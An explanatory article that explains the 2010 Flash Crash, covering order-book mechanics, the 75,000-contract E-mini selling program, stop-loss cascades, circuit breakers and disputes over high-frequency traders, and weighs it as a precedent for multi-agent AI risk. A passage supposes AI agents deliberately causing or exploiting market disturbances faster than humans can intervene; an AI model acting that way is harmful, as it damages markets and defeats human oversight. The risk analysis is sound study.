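# The 2010 Flash Crash and automated trading as a precedent for AI agents acting at machine speed

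## Automated trading and outcomes that no one chose

The Flash Crash was a sudden fall and recovery of US share and futures prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Leading share indices dropped and rebounded in less than half an hour, and the fall erased almost $1 trillion of market value, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Computer programs working for many different owners did much of the trading, and nobody has shown that any of those owners wanted a collapse.

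Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often cite the crash as a precedent. They are concerned about AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that take sequences of actions for a person or firm with little supervision. The person or firm that a program or agent acts for is its principal. A pension fund whose software sells shares is a principal, and so is a traveller whose AI agent books a flight. Whether the precedent is good depends on details of how markets work, which are explained first.

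### How an order moves a price

More than half of the world's financial markets use an order book, according to a count cited in *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). An order book lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and the exchange matches new orders against them. A trader who wants to buy at $9.98 or less sends a limit order. If no seller will accept that price, the order waits in the book as a bid. A trader who wants to trade at once sends a market order, which takes the best price available. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, warns investors in *Understanding Order Types* that a market order has no guaranteed price and that a large one may trade at several prices.

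The reason is easier to see in a hypothetical order book that leaves out sellers and contains only buyers' bids for a company's shares, placed at five prices.

| Bid price | Shares wanted at the start | Left after a market order to sell 1,000 | Left after a stop-loss order to sell 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.99 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.98 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| $9.97 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
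| $9.90 | 600 | 600 | 500 |

A fund sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. The exchange matches it with the highest bids first: 300 shares at $10.00, then 400 at $9.99, then 300 of the 500 at $9.98. The fund receives $9,990, which is $10 less than it would have received at the displayed price of $10.00, and the best remaining bid is $9.98. The price fell because the order used up the higher bids, even though nobody had learned anything new about the company.

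Now suppose that another investor has left a stop-loss order to sell 700 shares if the price reaches $9.98. A stop-loss order becomes a market order when the price reaches a stated level. This one fills the remaining bids for 200 shares at $9.98 and 400 at $9.97. The next bid is at $9.90, so the last 100 shares sell at that price. This order was smaller than the first but moved the price four times as far. If the company has 100 million shares, its market value at the latest price is down by $10 million, although only 1,700 shares, worth about $17,000, have changed hands. Figures for the value "erased" in a crash come from multiplying the fall in the latest price by all of a company's shares, which is also why the value can come back in minutes.

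A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a lot at once near the current price, and its depth is the quantity waiting there. Gould and colleagues note that liquidity is hard to define formally, so they use three properties that the economist Albert Kyle identified in 1985: tightness (how little it costs to get in and out of a position quickly), depth, and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a random shock). The invented book has no depth below $9.97. Its resiliency depends on how soon new bids arrive, which determines whether the price is back at $10.00 a minute later.

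*Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) explains that limit orders add liquidity, while market orders and cancellations remove it. Cancellations are easy to overlook because they produce no trade. Suppose one buyer in the starting book had bid for 100 of the shares at each of the five prices. If that buyer cancels all five bids before the fund sells, the fund's order ends at $9.97 instead of $9.98. If every other buyer cancels instead, bids for only 500 shares remain, and the fund's order uses them all up with 500 shares still to sell.

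Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, made the same point in their joint report on the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They wrote that one participant's withdrawal may not affect a market much, but that many withdrawals at the same time can cause a liquidity crisis (quoted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010*, 2010). In the extreme case, orders then trade at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote.

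### The traders and their programs

A market maker continuously offers to buy and to sell, asks slightly more than it bids, and earns the difference. It can lose money if the price falls while it is holding shares, or if the person on the other side of a trade knows something it doesn't. Older markets relied on a few large market makers, but an order book lets any trader post bids and offers, so firms with no formal duty to stay in the market have taken over much of this work. The futures market in which the 2010 crash began imposed no such duty on anyone, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues point out in *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records from that week.

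Many of these firms are high-frequency traders (HFTs), whose programs trade very often, within fractions of a second, and hold small positions briefly. They are good at passing shares from a seller to a buyer who arrives ten seconds later, but poor at holding a large quantity until a buyer arrives in an hour. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Huang and Wang in which limited capacity to hold shares is enough to cause a crash, even without bad news about the underlying companies. In the model, market makers keep only modest capacity to take on risk because being in the market all the time is costly. When sell orders suddenly exceed that capacity, market makers buy more only after the price has dropped enough to compensate them.

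High-frequency trading is only part of automated trading. A review by SEC staff (2014) explains that pension funds and mutual funds often have orders that are too large to execute all at once. For these orders, they use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them by a fixed rule. A fund can also arrange a single block trade, give the order to a broker or manage the trade itself, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The choice determines how much human judgement goes into each sale.

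Suppose a fund's program follows a fixed rule to sell, each minute, one tenth of what the whole market traded in the minute before. The aim is to stay inconspicuous by selling more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the program sells 2,000 in this one. But the buyers may be HFTs who promptly resell the contracts to one another. If this doubles volume to 40,000, the program sells 4,000 in the next minute, although no additional investor wants to own any of them. A market can be busy without being liquid, and the rule measures only how busy it is. The large seller of 2010 used a rule of this type, set at 9% of volume and without regard to price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to the loop between volume and selling, which is one of several competing explanations.

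The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that automated trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that studies had found some types of it may worsen periods of stress.

### How a fall in one market reaches another

A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a set price on a later date. An index future is based on the level of a share index, and the two sides settle in cash. The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $50,000 in May 2010, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. An investor with $50 million in US shares who fears a decline can keep the shares and hedge against the loss by selling about 1,000 E-minis. If the market then drops by 1%, the shares lose about $500,000 and the futures position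 gains about as much.

Investors can also buy the same index through an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which holds a basket of assets and whose shares trade on an exchange all day like a company's. The best-known ETF on the S&P 500 goes by its trading symbol, SPY. In the SEC's (2010) preliminary data, ETFs made up almost 70% of the 326 securities listed as affected by the crash.

The E-mini, SPY and the 500 shares all depend on the same companies, so their prices should move together. Arbitrage keeps them together. When heavy selling pushes the E-mini below the level that the share prices imply, an arbitrageur buys the futures, simultaneously sells SPY or the shares, and keeps the difference. The purchase supports the futures price, and the sale pushes the other prices down. So a fund that sells only futures in Chicago can lower share prices in New York, through traders who have no view on where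 the market ought to be. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that arbitrageurs moved to other venues during the Flash Crash and disruption was widespread within minutes.

### Malfunction, manipulation and interaction

Three quite different things can go wrong when programs trade, and accounts of crashes often run them together.

A program malfunctions when it does something its principal did not instruct it to do. If a firm means to buy 1,000 shares once and its software sends the order a thousand times, the firm's engineers can find the fault by examining that program alone, and the harm would have occurred even in a calm market. Testing helps with malfunctions, as does a kill switch, which lets a firm or an authority stop particular programs while everyone else goes on trading.

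A market can be manipulated without a fault in any program. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large sell orders, intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. Other traders' programs respond to the apparent selling pressure by lowering their bids, the price drops, and the spoofer buys at the lower price. This is manipulation because of one trader's purpose, so the remedy is market surveillance and prosecution.

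The remaining possibility is that sound programs interact badly. An emergent outcome here means a result of many agents interacting that no principal instructed any agent to produce and that no single agent's malfunction explains. In the invented order book, the fund wanted to sell some shares, the investor with the stop-loss order wanted protection against a loss, and the buyers who cancelled wanted to avoid owning something that was falling in price. Each aim was reasonable, and each order worked as intended. Gould and colleagues treat order books as complex systems because patterns in the whole market emerge from local interactions between many different traders.

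*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a mathematical example of the same problem outside markets. Q-learning is a simple method for a program to learn, by trial and reward, which action to take in each situation. Under modest conditions, a program learning alone will settle on the best policy, but several programs with partly conflicting interests can cycle through policies without ever settling. Testing each program alone would not reveal the problem. The same pattern can also occur without computers. In a bank run, each depositor who hurries to withdraw is acting sensibly, given what the others are doing. Automation speeds up the process and removes the moment when a person might have hesitated.

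Some events do not fit a single category. An instruction to sell regardless of price may be reckless, but a program that carries it out has not malfunctioned, and the damage is emergent only to the extent that it depended on how other traders' programs reacted. A manipulator may also put pressure on prices that the market would have absorbed on a quieter day. It makes more sense to ask how much each cause contributed to the damage than to choose one label.

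### The argument from the crash

People who use the 2010 crash as a precedent for AI agents argue roughly as follows. Each trading program did what its principal asked, but together the programs produced an outcome that none of the principals wanted, too fast for people to stop it. AI agents will also act in large numbers, for many principals and at machine speed, so they can produce the same sort of outcome wherever they interact. Markets responded to the crash with automatic brakes, and AI agents need something similar. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the crash as a case study, and related worries are still current. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach, and an expert commenting in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) foresees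 agents exploiting weaknesses faster than humans can intervene.

The argument contains four claims, and they can be true or false separately:

1. No one chose the outcome.
2. People could not intervene in time.
3. Automatic halts are an adequate remedy.
4. The same holds for AI agents.

The claim that no one chose a crash has two readings. The weak reading is that no principal wanted prices to collapse, which would be true even if one firm's blunder did all the damage. The strong reading is that no single principal's error or scheme explains the collapse, so an investigator who examined each program separately would still not find the cause. A crash is an emergent outcome only on the strong reading. Testing that reading requires examining who sold, what they had instructed their programs to do, and whether prices would still have collapsed if any one of those sellers had been absent.

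Whether people could have intervened depends on how long the event lasted and who had the authority to act. No person can respond to a fall that is over in half a second. If the fall takes several minutes, a trader who understands what is happening can switch off a program, but that may not help. A firm that pulls its bids out of a falling market is controlling its own program, but it is also removing liquidity. Effective intervention may require control over the market as a whole, which no trader has.

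A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far. In 2010 a five-second pause in E-mini trading came just before prices steadied, and the joint report cited this as evidence that a pause gives people time to reconsider and lets algorithms reset. A halt works only if a number, such as a price, reveals trouble as it happens, an operator has the power to stop everyone at once, and it is safe to do nothing for a while. A halt in one market is a partial remedy at best if the selling moves to another market that is still open.

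The programs of 2010 mostly followed narrow rules about prices and quantities. An AI agent of the sort that Reid and colleagues describe plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats, and it can change its strategy along the way. That flexibility could help or do harm. An agent might notice that a price makes no sense and hold off, where a fixed rule would have kept selling. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) stresses that the programs of 2010 were algorithms, not AI agents, and expects autonomous agents to have more flexible ways to exploit a disturbance or even cause one on purpose. If an agent did cause one on purpose, the agent would have chosen the outcome, even if its principals had not.

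## The crash of 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Investors were already selling on the morning of 6 May 2010. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, told a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that they were worried about Greece's finances, the British election and a forthcoming report on American jobs. At 2 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 1.5%, a bad but ordinary fall for one day.

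| Time (Eastern) | Dow Jones average | Change from previous day's close |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 10,707 | −1.5% |
| 2:42 p.m. | 10,446 | −3.9% |
| 2:47 p.m. | 9,873 | −9.2% |
| About 90 seconds later | 10,416 | −4.2% |
| 3:00 p.m. | 10,405 | −4.3% |
| Close | 10,520 | −3.2% |

In their joint report of 30 September 2010, CFTC and SEC staff describe two liquidity crises within those minutes. The first, in the E-mini, ended shortly after 2:45 p.m. The second was in individual shares and ETFs, some of which reached their lowest prices while the E-mini was recovering.

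### A busy market with few bids

The value of the bids waiting in the E-mini's order book fell from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., according to the CFTC and SEC. A trader who leaves a bid in the book can be made to buy at that price even if bad news arrives a second later, so nervous traders bid for fewer contracts or stop bidding.

Trading was unusually heavy that day, although the market had lost more than half of its depth since the morning. Traders exchanged 5.7 million E-minis, compared with an average of about 2.2 million a day in 2009, according to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010). Donohue was chief executive of CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades.

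### The program to sell 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. It had no minimum price and no minimum time over which to spread the sales.

Setting up such a program takes little effort. According to the CFTC, an investor chooses an algorithm from a drop-down menu on a broker's system, enters settings such as the period for the order and the largest share of volume it may take, and clicks "OK". The fund's staff therefore decided how fast the program could sell before it sold its first contract. The exchange rejected any single E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts, as Donohue describes. This limit was meant to catch typing errors, and a program that splits a large order into small ones passes the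 check however much it sells in total.

Three groups bought the contracts at first: HFTs and other intermediaries, investors who wanted to hold E-minis, and arbitrageurs who simultaneously sold SPY or individual shares. Only the investors absorbed the selling pressure. Arbitrageurs moved it to the share market, and HFTs held the contracts only until they could resell them. The HFTs accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., according to the CFTC and SEC. The E-mini fell by about 3% in those minutes.

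The HFTs' limits were small compared with the size of the program. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all the intermediaries in their data never exceeded 6,000 contracts between 3 and 6 May, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. At its average pace before the low, the program sold 6,000 contracts in a little over two minutes.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, roughly 2,700 a minute. It finished at around 2:51 p.m., according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before. Prices rose for most of that time. The speed of the fund's selling therefore can't explain the fall by itself, since the market absorbed faster selling once enough buyers had returned. How much the program contributed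 is still in dispute.

The fund company had sold at least as many E-minis in a single day once before in the previous 12 months. That time, it combined orders entered by hand with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. According to the CFTC and SEC, it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. Its average pace was at most 250 contracts a minute in the earlier sale and nearly 4,000 on 6 May.

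This is the most useful comparison in the case because the seller and the contract were the same and the sizes were similar. But the market was already under stress on 6 May, so both the method and the conditions were different, and nobody can say how prices would have reacted to the slower method that afternoon. The comparison does show that the fund could have sold more slowly. At the earlier pace, though, it would have sold fewer than 26,000 contracts between 2:32 p.m. and the E-mini's daily break at 4:15 p.m., and would have gone into the evening with most of its shares unhedged.

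### How a volume target can feed itself

The earlier example of a fund selling a tenth of the volume showed how a program's own sales can make it sell faster. How much faster depends on how often each contract changes hands, as a simple calculation shows. The calculation uses invented quantities and ignores prices.

Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute for reasons unrelated to the program, and each contract the program sells adds m contracts to the market's volume. If an investor buys the contract and keeps it, m is 1. If an HFT buys it and it changes hands four more times within the minute, m is 5.

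In its first minute the program sells 0.09B. Those sales add 0.09B × m to the volume, so in the next minute the program sells 9% of a larger number. Each increase leads to a further increase that is 0.09m times as large. If 0.09m is less than 1, the increases shrink and the program's sales, S, settle at a level where they are 9% of everything traded:

S = 0.09 × (B + mS), which gives S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09m)

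The table shows the result if other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute.

| Volume added per contract sold (m) | Sales settle at | Contracts sold per minute | Total volume per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10B | 1,980 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 0.16B | 3,270 | 36,400 |
| 10 | 0.90B | 18,000 | 200,000 |
| Above about 11 | no limit | keeps rising | keeps rising |

Going from five resales to ten matters far more than going from one to five. In each of the first three rows, the program is selling 9% of the volume, as instructed. If the fund's staff checked only that percentage, they would see 9% whether the program was selling 2,000 contracts a minute or 18,000.

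The program would take a while to reach 18,000 contracts a minute, however. With m at 10, it sells 1,800 in the first minute, 3,420 in the second, 4,878 in the third and about 13,400 in the 13th. Someone who watched the number of contracts instead of the percentage would have time to notice.

Nobody has measured m for 6 May, and it surely changed from minute to minute. The program accounted for about 9% of trading on average, so the 35,000 contracts it sold before 2:45 p.m. imply a total volume of about 390,000. Nobody can tell from that total how many of the trades the program set off, because many other people were selling too.

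A 14-second burst of trading gives better evidence of what the rule could do. The CFTC and SEC reported that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m., HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly buying and reselling quickly. They ended up with only about 200 more contracts than they had started with, so they had absorbed only that much selling pressure. But a program that takes 9% of the previous minute's volume would respond to 27,000 extra trades by selling about 2,400 more contracts. Those sales would have come mostly after the low, which fits the program's faster pace during the recovery.

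### The last half-second and the five-second halt

By 2:45:28 p.m., the E-mini's order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts. These bids were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. A sale much smaller than what the fund's program sold in a minute could now empty the book.

Donohue reports that several traders then sold a total of 1,100 contracts in about half a second, during which the price fell 12.75 index points. The last six points of that drop came in five milliseconds, on sales of only about 400 contracts worth roughly $21 million.

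Stop-loss orders caused most of this final drop, as in the invented order book shown earlier. When the price reached 1,062, it triggered a stop order to sell 150 contracts, which pushed the price down to 1,060.25. That triggered more stop orders, which pushed it to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts was set at that level and pushed the price to 1,056, which would have triggered still more stop orders.

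The exchange had a safeguard against this as well. It automatically gave each stop order in the E-mini a limit three points beyond its trigger price, so that a sell order could not execute below that limit. The two steps of the cascade, from 1,062 to 1,059 and from 1,059 to 1,056, are each exactly three points long. The safeguard apparently limited each order but did not stop the cascade, because the lowest price permitted to one order was the trigger price of the next. No trader could have seen the whole chain coming. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange published waiting orders only up to ten price steps from the latest trade, which is 2.5 points in the E-mini.

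A mechanism called Stop Logic ended the cascade. If the combined effect of executing stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points, the exchange's computer stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange does not accept market orders. An auction then sets a single opening price, as at the start of each trading day.

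In continuous trading, a sell order takes whatever bids are in the book at that millisecond, even if a hundred more would have arrived within a second. During a pause, bids can accumulate before anyone trades against them. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75, three price steps above its low, and rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

Donohue gives the pause much of the credit for this recovery, but he was not a neutral witness, because his company designed the mechanism and wanted other markets to adopt something like it. The timing supports him. The price stopped falling at the pause and the fund's program kept selling afterwards, so new buyers must have come in. But SPY had no such mechanism and began to recover at nearly the same moment. Arbitrageurs may have passed the E-mini's recovery on to SPY, or buyers may have decided that both were cheap. Stop Logic had also halted the E-mini several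 times in the autumn of 2008, under what the CFTC and SEC call similar conditions. One recovery after one pause is modest evidence, though it is what one would expect from the way the mechanism works.

The circuit breaker that would have stopped share trading across the country did not trigger. The rules at the time set thresholds at falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, and the Dow's worst loss was 9.16%. Donohue points out that the threshold in force at that time of day was 20%, so the fall would have had to be more than twice as deep to halt trading.

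### The second crisis, in single shares and ETFs

Many firms that normally bought and sold shares all day had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, until someone had looked at the situation. At around 2:45 p.m., systems at many of these firms began pausing at the same time.

The people in charge then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told CFTC and SEC staff that they had wondered whether their price data was wrong and whether exchanges would later cancel some of their trades. Because so many different prices were falling at once, some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms returned with less generous prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number stayed out of the market.

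Each of these decisions was prudent, but the pauses worked differently from the one that had just helped the E-mini. Stop Logic held back buyers and sellers together, while a firm that paused its own trading removed its bids and left everyone else free to sell. Investors' stop-loss orders were still active and now had fewer orders in the book to trade against.

About 86% of securities had daily lows less than 10% below their 2:40 p.m. prices, according to the CFTC and SEC. The other 14% fell further, and the worst falls came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Procter & Gamble, a household-goods company and a member of the Dow, reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15 p.m., down about 36%. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54 p.m., almost two and a half minutes after the E-mini's low.

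Donohue blames a lack of coordination between exchanges for the continued fall in individual shares after the E-mini had recovered. The New York Stock Exchange had "liquidity replenishment points", at which trading in a share switched from automatic matching to a slower auction managed by a person, to give that person time to find more buyers. Other exchanges kept trading the same share automatically, so a seller in a hurry could go to one of them and find even fewer buy orders.

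The times in his statement support this for two of his three examples. The New York exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 p.m. and in Accenture at 2:46:10, and both stocks reached their lows more than a minute later. But 3M reached its low at 2:45:47, nearly five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in it at 2:50:36, so sellers avoiding the slower auction can't have caused that fall. Schapiro also reports a contrary opinion, that the slower auctions attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

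### Prices of a cent and of $100,000

Accenture's price of one cent came from a stub quote. A market maker that had to quote but did not want to trade could bid one cent and offer to sell at $100,000, expecting that there would always be better prices in between. When the better bids disappeared, a market order to sell could trade only with the one-cent bid. Some buyers likewise paid as much as $100,000 a share after the better offers disappeared.

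Many sellers cannot have wanted these prices. The CFTC and SEC found that short sales made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m., and about 90% in the following five minutes. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. Someone who shorts a share at one cent can gain at most one cent, but loses $39.99 if the price returns to $40. No person looking at that trade would have agreed to it, but a market order executes at the best available price, however low.

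The crash affected ETFs more than any other type of security. According to Schapiro, more than a quarter of them temporarily fell to less than half of their 2 p.m. prices. One ETF company told the SEC that 14 of its US share funds had traded at 15 cents or less, while its US bond funds had traded at reasonable prices. The funds' managers noticed nothing wrong inside the funds and calculated the value of the holdings at the end of the day as usual, because the underlying shares still had most of their value.

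A share in a fund that owns a broad basket of stocks can't be worth 15 cents when the basket has lost only a tenth of its value. Arbitrage would normally close the gap between the fund's price and the value of its holdings, but on 6 May it was hard to do with confidence because prices in the basket were also moving violently. The CFTC and SEC suggest that ETF market makers may have held back because they could not hedge.

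Exchanges may also have had a problem passing orders to one another. Shortly before 2:40 p.m., two exchanges run by NASDAQ stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the home exchange of almost all ETFs. The rules allowed an exchange to do this when another repeatedly took more than a second to reply. NYSE Arca denied having any fault that justified the step, and the preliminary investigation left the question open. A later study by Madhavan, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that trading in the ETFs that fell to stub quotes was relatively fragmented across trading venues.

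### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, the stock exchanges agreed to cancel all trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities, or about one in 850 of the more than 17 million trades in listed shares and ETFs between 2 and 3 p.m.

The 60% cutoff for cancelling trades was arbitrary. Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40 p.m. An investor whose stop-loss order sold it at $16 got the share back, but one whose order sold at $17 did not, and lost $23 a share if the price returned to $40.

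During the crash, nobody knew how far a share's price had to fall before the exchanges would cancel a trade, and this gave firms a reason to stay away. Suppose a firm bought a share at $15 and resold it a minute later at $30, expecting to make $15. If the exchange then cancelled the purchase, which was more than 60% below the earlier price, but let the sale stand, the firm would owe a share it no longer had. It would have to buy one at $40 and would lose $10. Buying at very low prices would have stopped the fall, but the prospect of cancellations made it risky.

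The E-mini's exchange, by contrast, published in advance the range of prices within which it would not cancel a trade, and Donohue reports that it cancelled none on 6 May. He adds that no trader in its markets had reported executing a trade by mistake. Early investigations also found no evidence that a typing error, hackers or terrorists had triggered the crash.

### What people could have done

The fund's staff had about 13 minutes between starting the program and the E-mini's low. That was enough time to look at a screen and cancel an order, so the market's speed did not prevent them from stopping the program. It is less clear that they had a reason to. They wanted protection against falling share prices, so from inside one firm, the decline would have looked like a good reason to finish the hedge.

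Other traders could see that someone was selling heavily, but not who it was or what rule the seller was following. The public data on the E-mini showed prices and quantities without names. Some traders might have been willing to buy if they had known that a single investor was hedging and would finish within 20 minutes, but they could not tell the fund's orders from those of someone who had heard terrible news.

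The exchange was better placed because it could monitor automated systems in real time. But its automatic checks screened for oversized single orders, floods of messages and chains of stop orders. A program that steadily sold 9% of the volume fit none of these categories and broke no rule.

The last half-second before the halt was too short for anyone to act, so people could affect it only through the Stop Logic threshold they had set beforehand.

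The share market's crisis lasted for minutes, and people did make decisions during it, but they were overwhelmed by how many they had to make. Some firms switched to manual trading after their systems paused, but could follow only some of their usual securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold, according to the CFTC and SEC. Buyers returned as firms confirmed that their data was sound, and by about 3 p.m. most securities were trading at sensible prices again.

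## Competing explanations of the 2010 crash

CFTC and SEC staff blamed the crash on a large sale in a market already short of buyers. Others have blamed high-frequency traders, a manipulator in London, or a breakdown in the links between markets. If one firm's blunder or one man's fraud explains the crash, then the crash is poor evidence of what happens when many programs that each work properly interact.

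The dispute is hard to settle. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that nobody can rerun the afternoon, and that researchers don't have the specifications of the programs that were trading. Researchers must infer from records of orders and trades what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

### The fund's selling program

The day after the joint report appeared, CME Group (2010), which owns the E-mini's exchange, published figures that made the fund's sale look small. By its count, the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

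Nobody has shown that these figures are wrong, but they are all shares of volume, which counts a contract every time it changes hands. Suppose the fund sells a contract to an HFT, which sells it to a second HFT, which sells it to a pension fund. Volume is three contracts and the first fund's share is one third, although it supplied all the selling that a lasting buyer had to absorb. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the joint report's own caution against treating volume as liquidity.

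The figure of less than 5% is also partly due to the program basing its sales on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new. The fund's share could therefore shrink even as the program sold faster.

A better comparison uses net sales, which leave out contracts that a trader buys and quickly resells. The 2011 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues identifies "fundamental" buyers and sellers, accounts that traded mostly in one direction that day. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., these sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. The final version puts the gap at 33,944 contracts. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in those minutes, roughly equal to the whole gap.

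The same data give CME Group some support, however. Net sales by fundamental sellers were about 15 times as large as in the same minutes of the previous three days. Without the fund's 35,000 contracts, they were still more than eight times the usual amount. This subtraction is rough, because the fund's sales lowered the price and must have influenced everyone else, but a lot of people still wanted to sell.

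Accounts also differ on the type of orders the fund sent. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund sent only limit orders, which waited for buyers and so used up no bids. Kirilenko and colleagues report that two finance researchers, Menkveld and Yueshen, obtained the fund's own trading data and found that half its orders were limit orders and half were market orders.

An earlier version of Menkveld's research, quoted on the blog of the broker Themis Trading, concluded that the fund's trades had not directly caused any of the steep falls before the halt. This counts against the explanation that the fund's own orders pushed the price down step by step. The fund could still have had an indirect effect if its contracts filled the limited capacity of HFTs and arbitrageurs, whose sales then moved the price.

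Aldrich and his co-authors support the regulators' explanation, which they found consistent with the available order-book data at millisecond intervals. They also built a simulation in which a sale like the fund's, under that day's conditions, produces a crash without any news. This shows that the mechanism can work, but they accept that other explanations might also fit.

They identify the fund company as Waddell & Reed, whose order Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls "large but basically unremarkable". That description slightly understates how unusual the order was. According to the joint report, the sale produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position since the start of the year, and only two single-day selling programs in the previous 12 months had been as large.

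### High-frequency traders

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues could test this belief because they studied the exchange's confidential records for 3 to 6 May 2010, which identify the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade.

More than 15,000 accounts traded in that period. Since the E-mini had no official market makers, the researchers classified accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it met three conditions on the days before the crash:

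- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day.
- Its position at the end of the day was, on average, no more than 5% of the number of contracts it had traded.
- Its position stayed close to that final level from minute to minute, with a typical deviation of no more than 0.5% of its daily volume.

The researchers classified the 16 intermediaries with the most trades as high-frequency traders (HFTs) and the rest as market makers. The average HFT account traded about 30 times as often as the average market maker account. The classification used only trading from 3 to 5 May, so an HFT that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in the group and the researchers could detect the change.

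| | Daily average, 3–5 May | 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| HFTs' share of volume | 34.22% | 28.57% |
| Market makers' share of volume | 10.49% | 9.00% |
| Part of HFTs' volume that took waiting orders | 49.86% | 46.59% |
| Part of market makers' volume that took waiting orders | 34.99% | 32.49% |

The HFTs traded more on 6 May, but their share of volume fell because total volume more than doubled. The 16 accounts traded about 1.46 million contracts that day, up from an average of roughly 820,000 a day over the previous three days. Even so, their net holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days.

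In the central test, the researchers compared the change in the HFTs' holdings each second with the price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before it. On the earlier days, the HFTs bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, then tended to reverse direction about ten seconds later. Market makers at first did the opposite, buying as the price fell. During the fall on 6 May, all but one of the terms that would have shown a change in the HFTs' behaviour were statistically insignificant, whereas the market makers' pattern did change.

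Judging by their trades, the HFTs behaved as usual on 6 May. On an ordinary day, other traders readily buy what an HFT wants to sell. On 6 May, the same behaviour led the HFTs to sell into a falling market just before the halt, while the slower market makers held on to what they had bought. This is the best evidence from the crash that individual programs can contribute to an abnormal result while behaving as they usually do.

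The test behind this finding could easily have missed a real change, because the fall lasted only 808 seconds. The study also covered only completed trades, so it would not have detected an HFT that kept trading in its usual way while cancelling many of its other bids.

The authors also described the HFTs' role more cautiously over time. In the 2011 draft, they concluded that the HFTs had not triggered the crash but had "exacerbated market volatility" by their response to the selling. They added that the HFTs could neither have caused nor prevented the fall without dramatically changing their strategies, and described the rapid reselling before the low as a "hot potato" effect.

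The abstract of the 2017 version makes no claim about volatility and reports only that the HFTs' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The body says only that the HFTs' sales "coincided with" further declines, and it draws no causal conclusions from the relationship between holdings and prices. People can therefore cite the same research to argue either that HFTs made the crash worse or that they behaved normally. Both may be true, but the first depends on a causal inference that the paper no longer makes.

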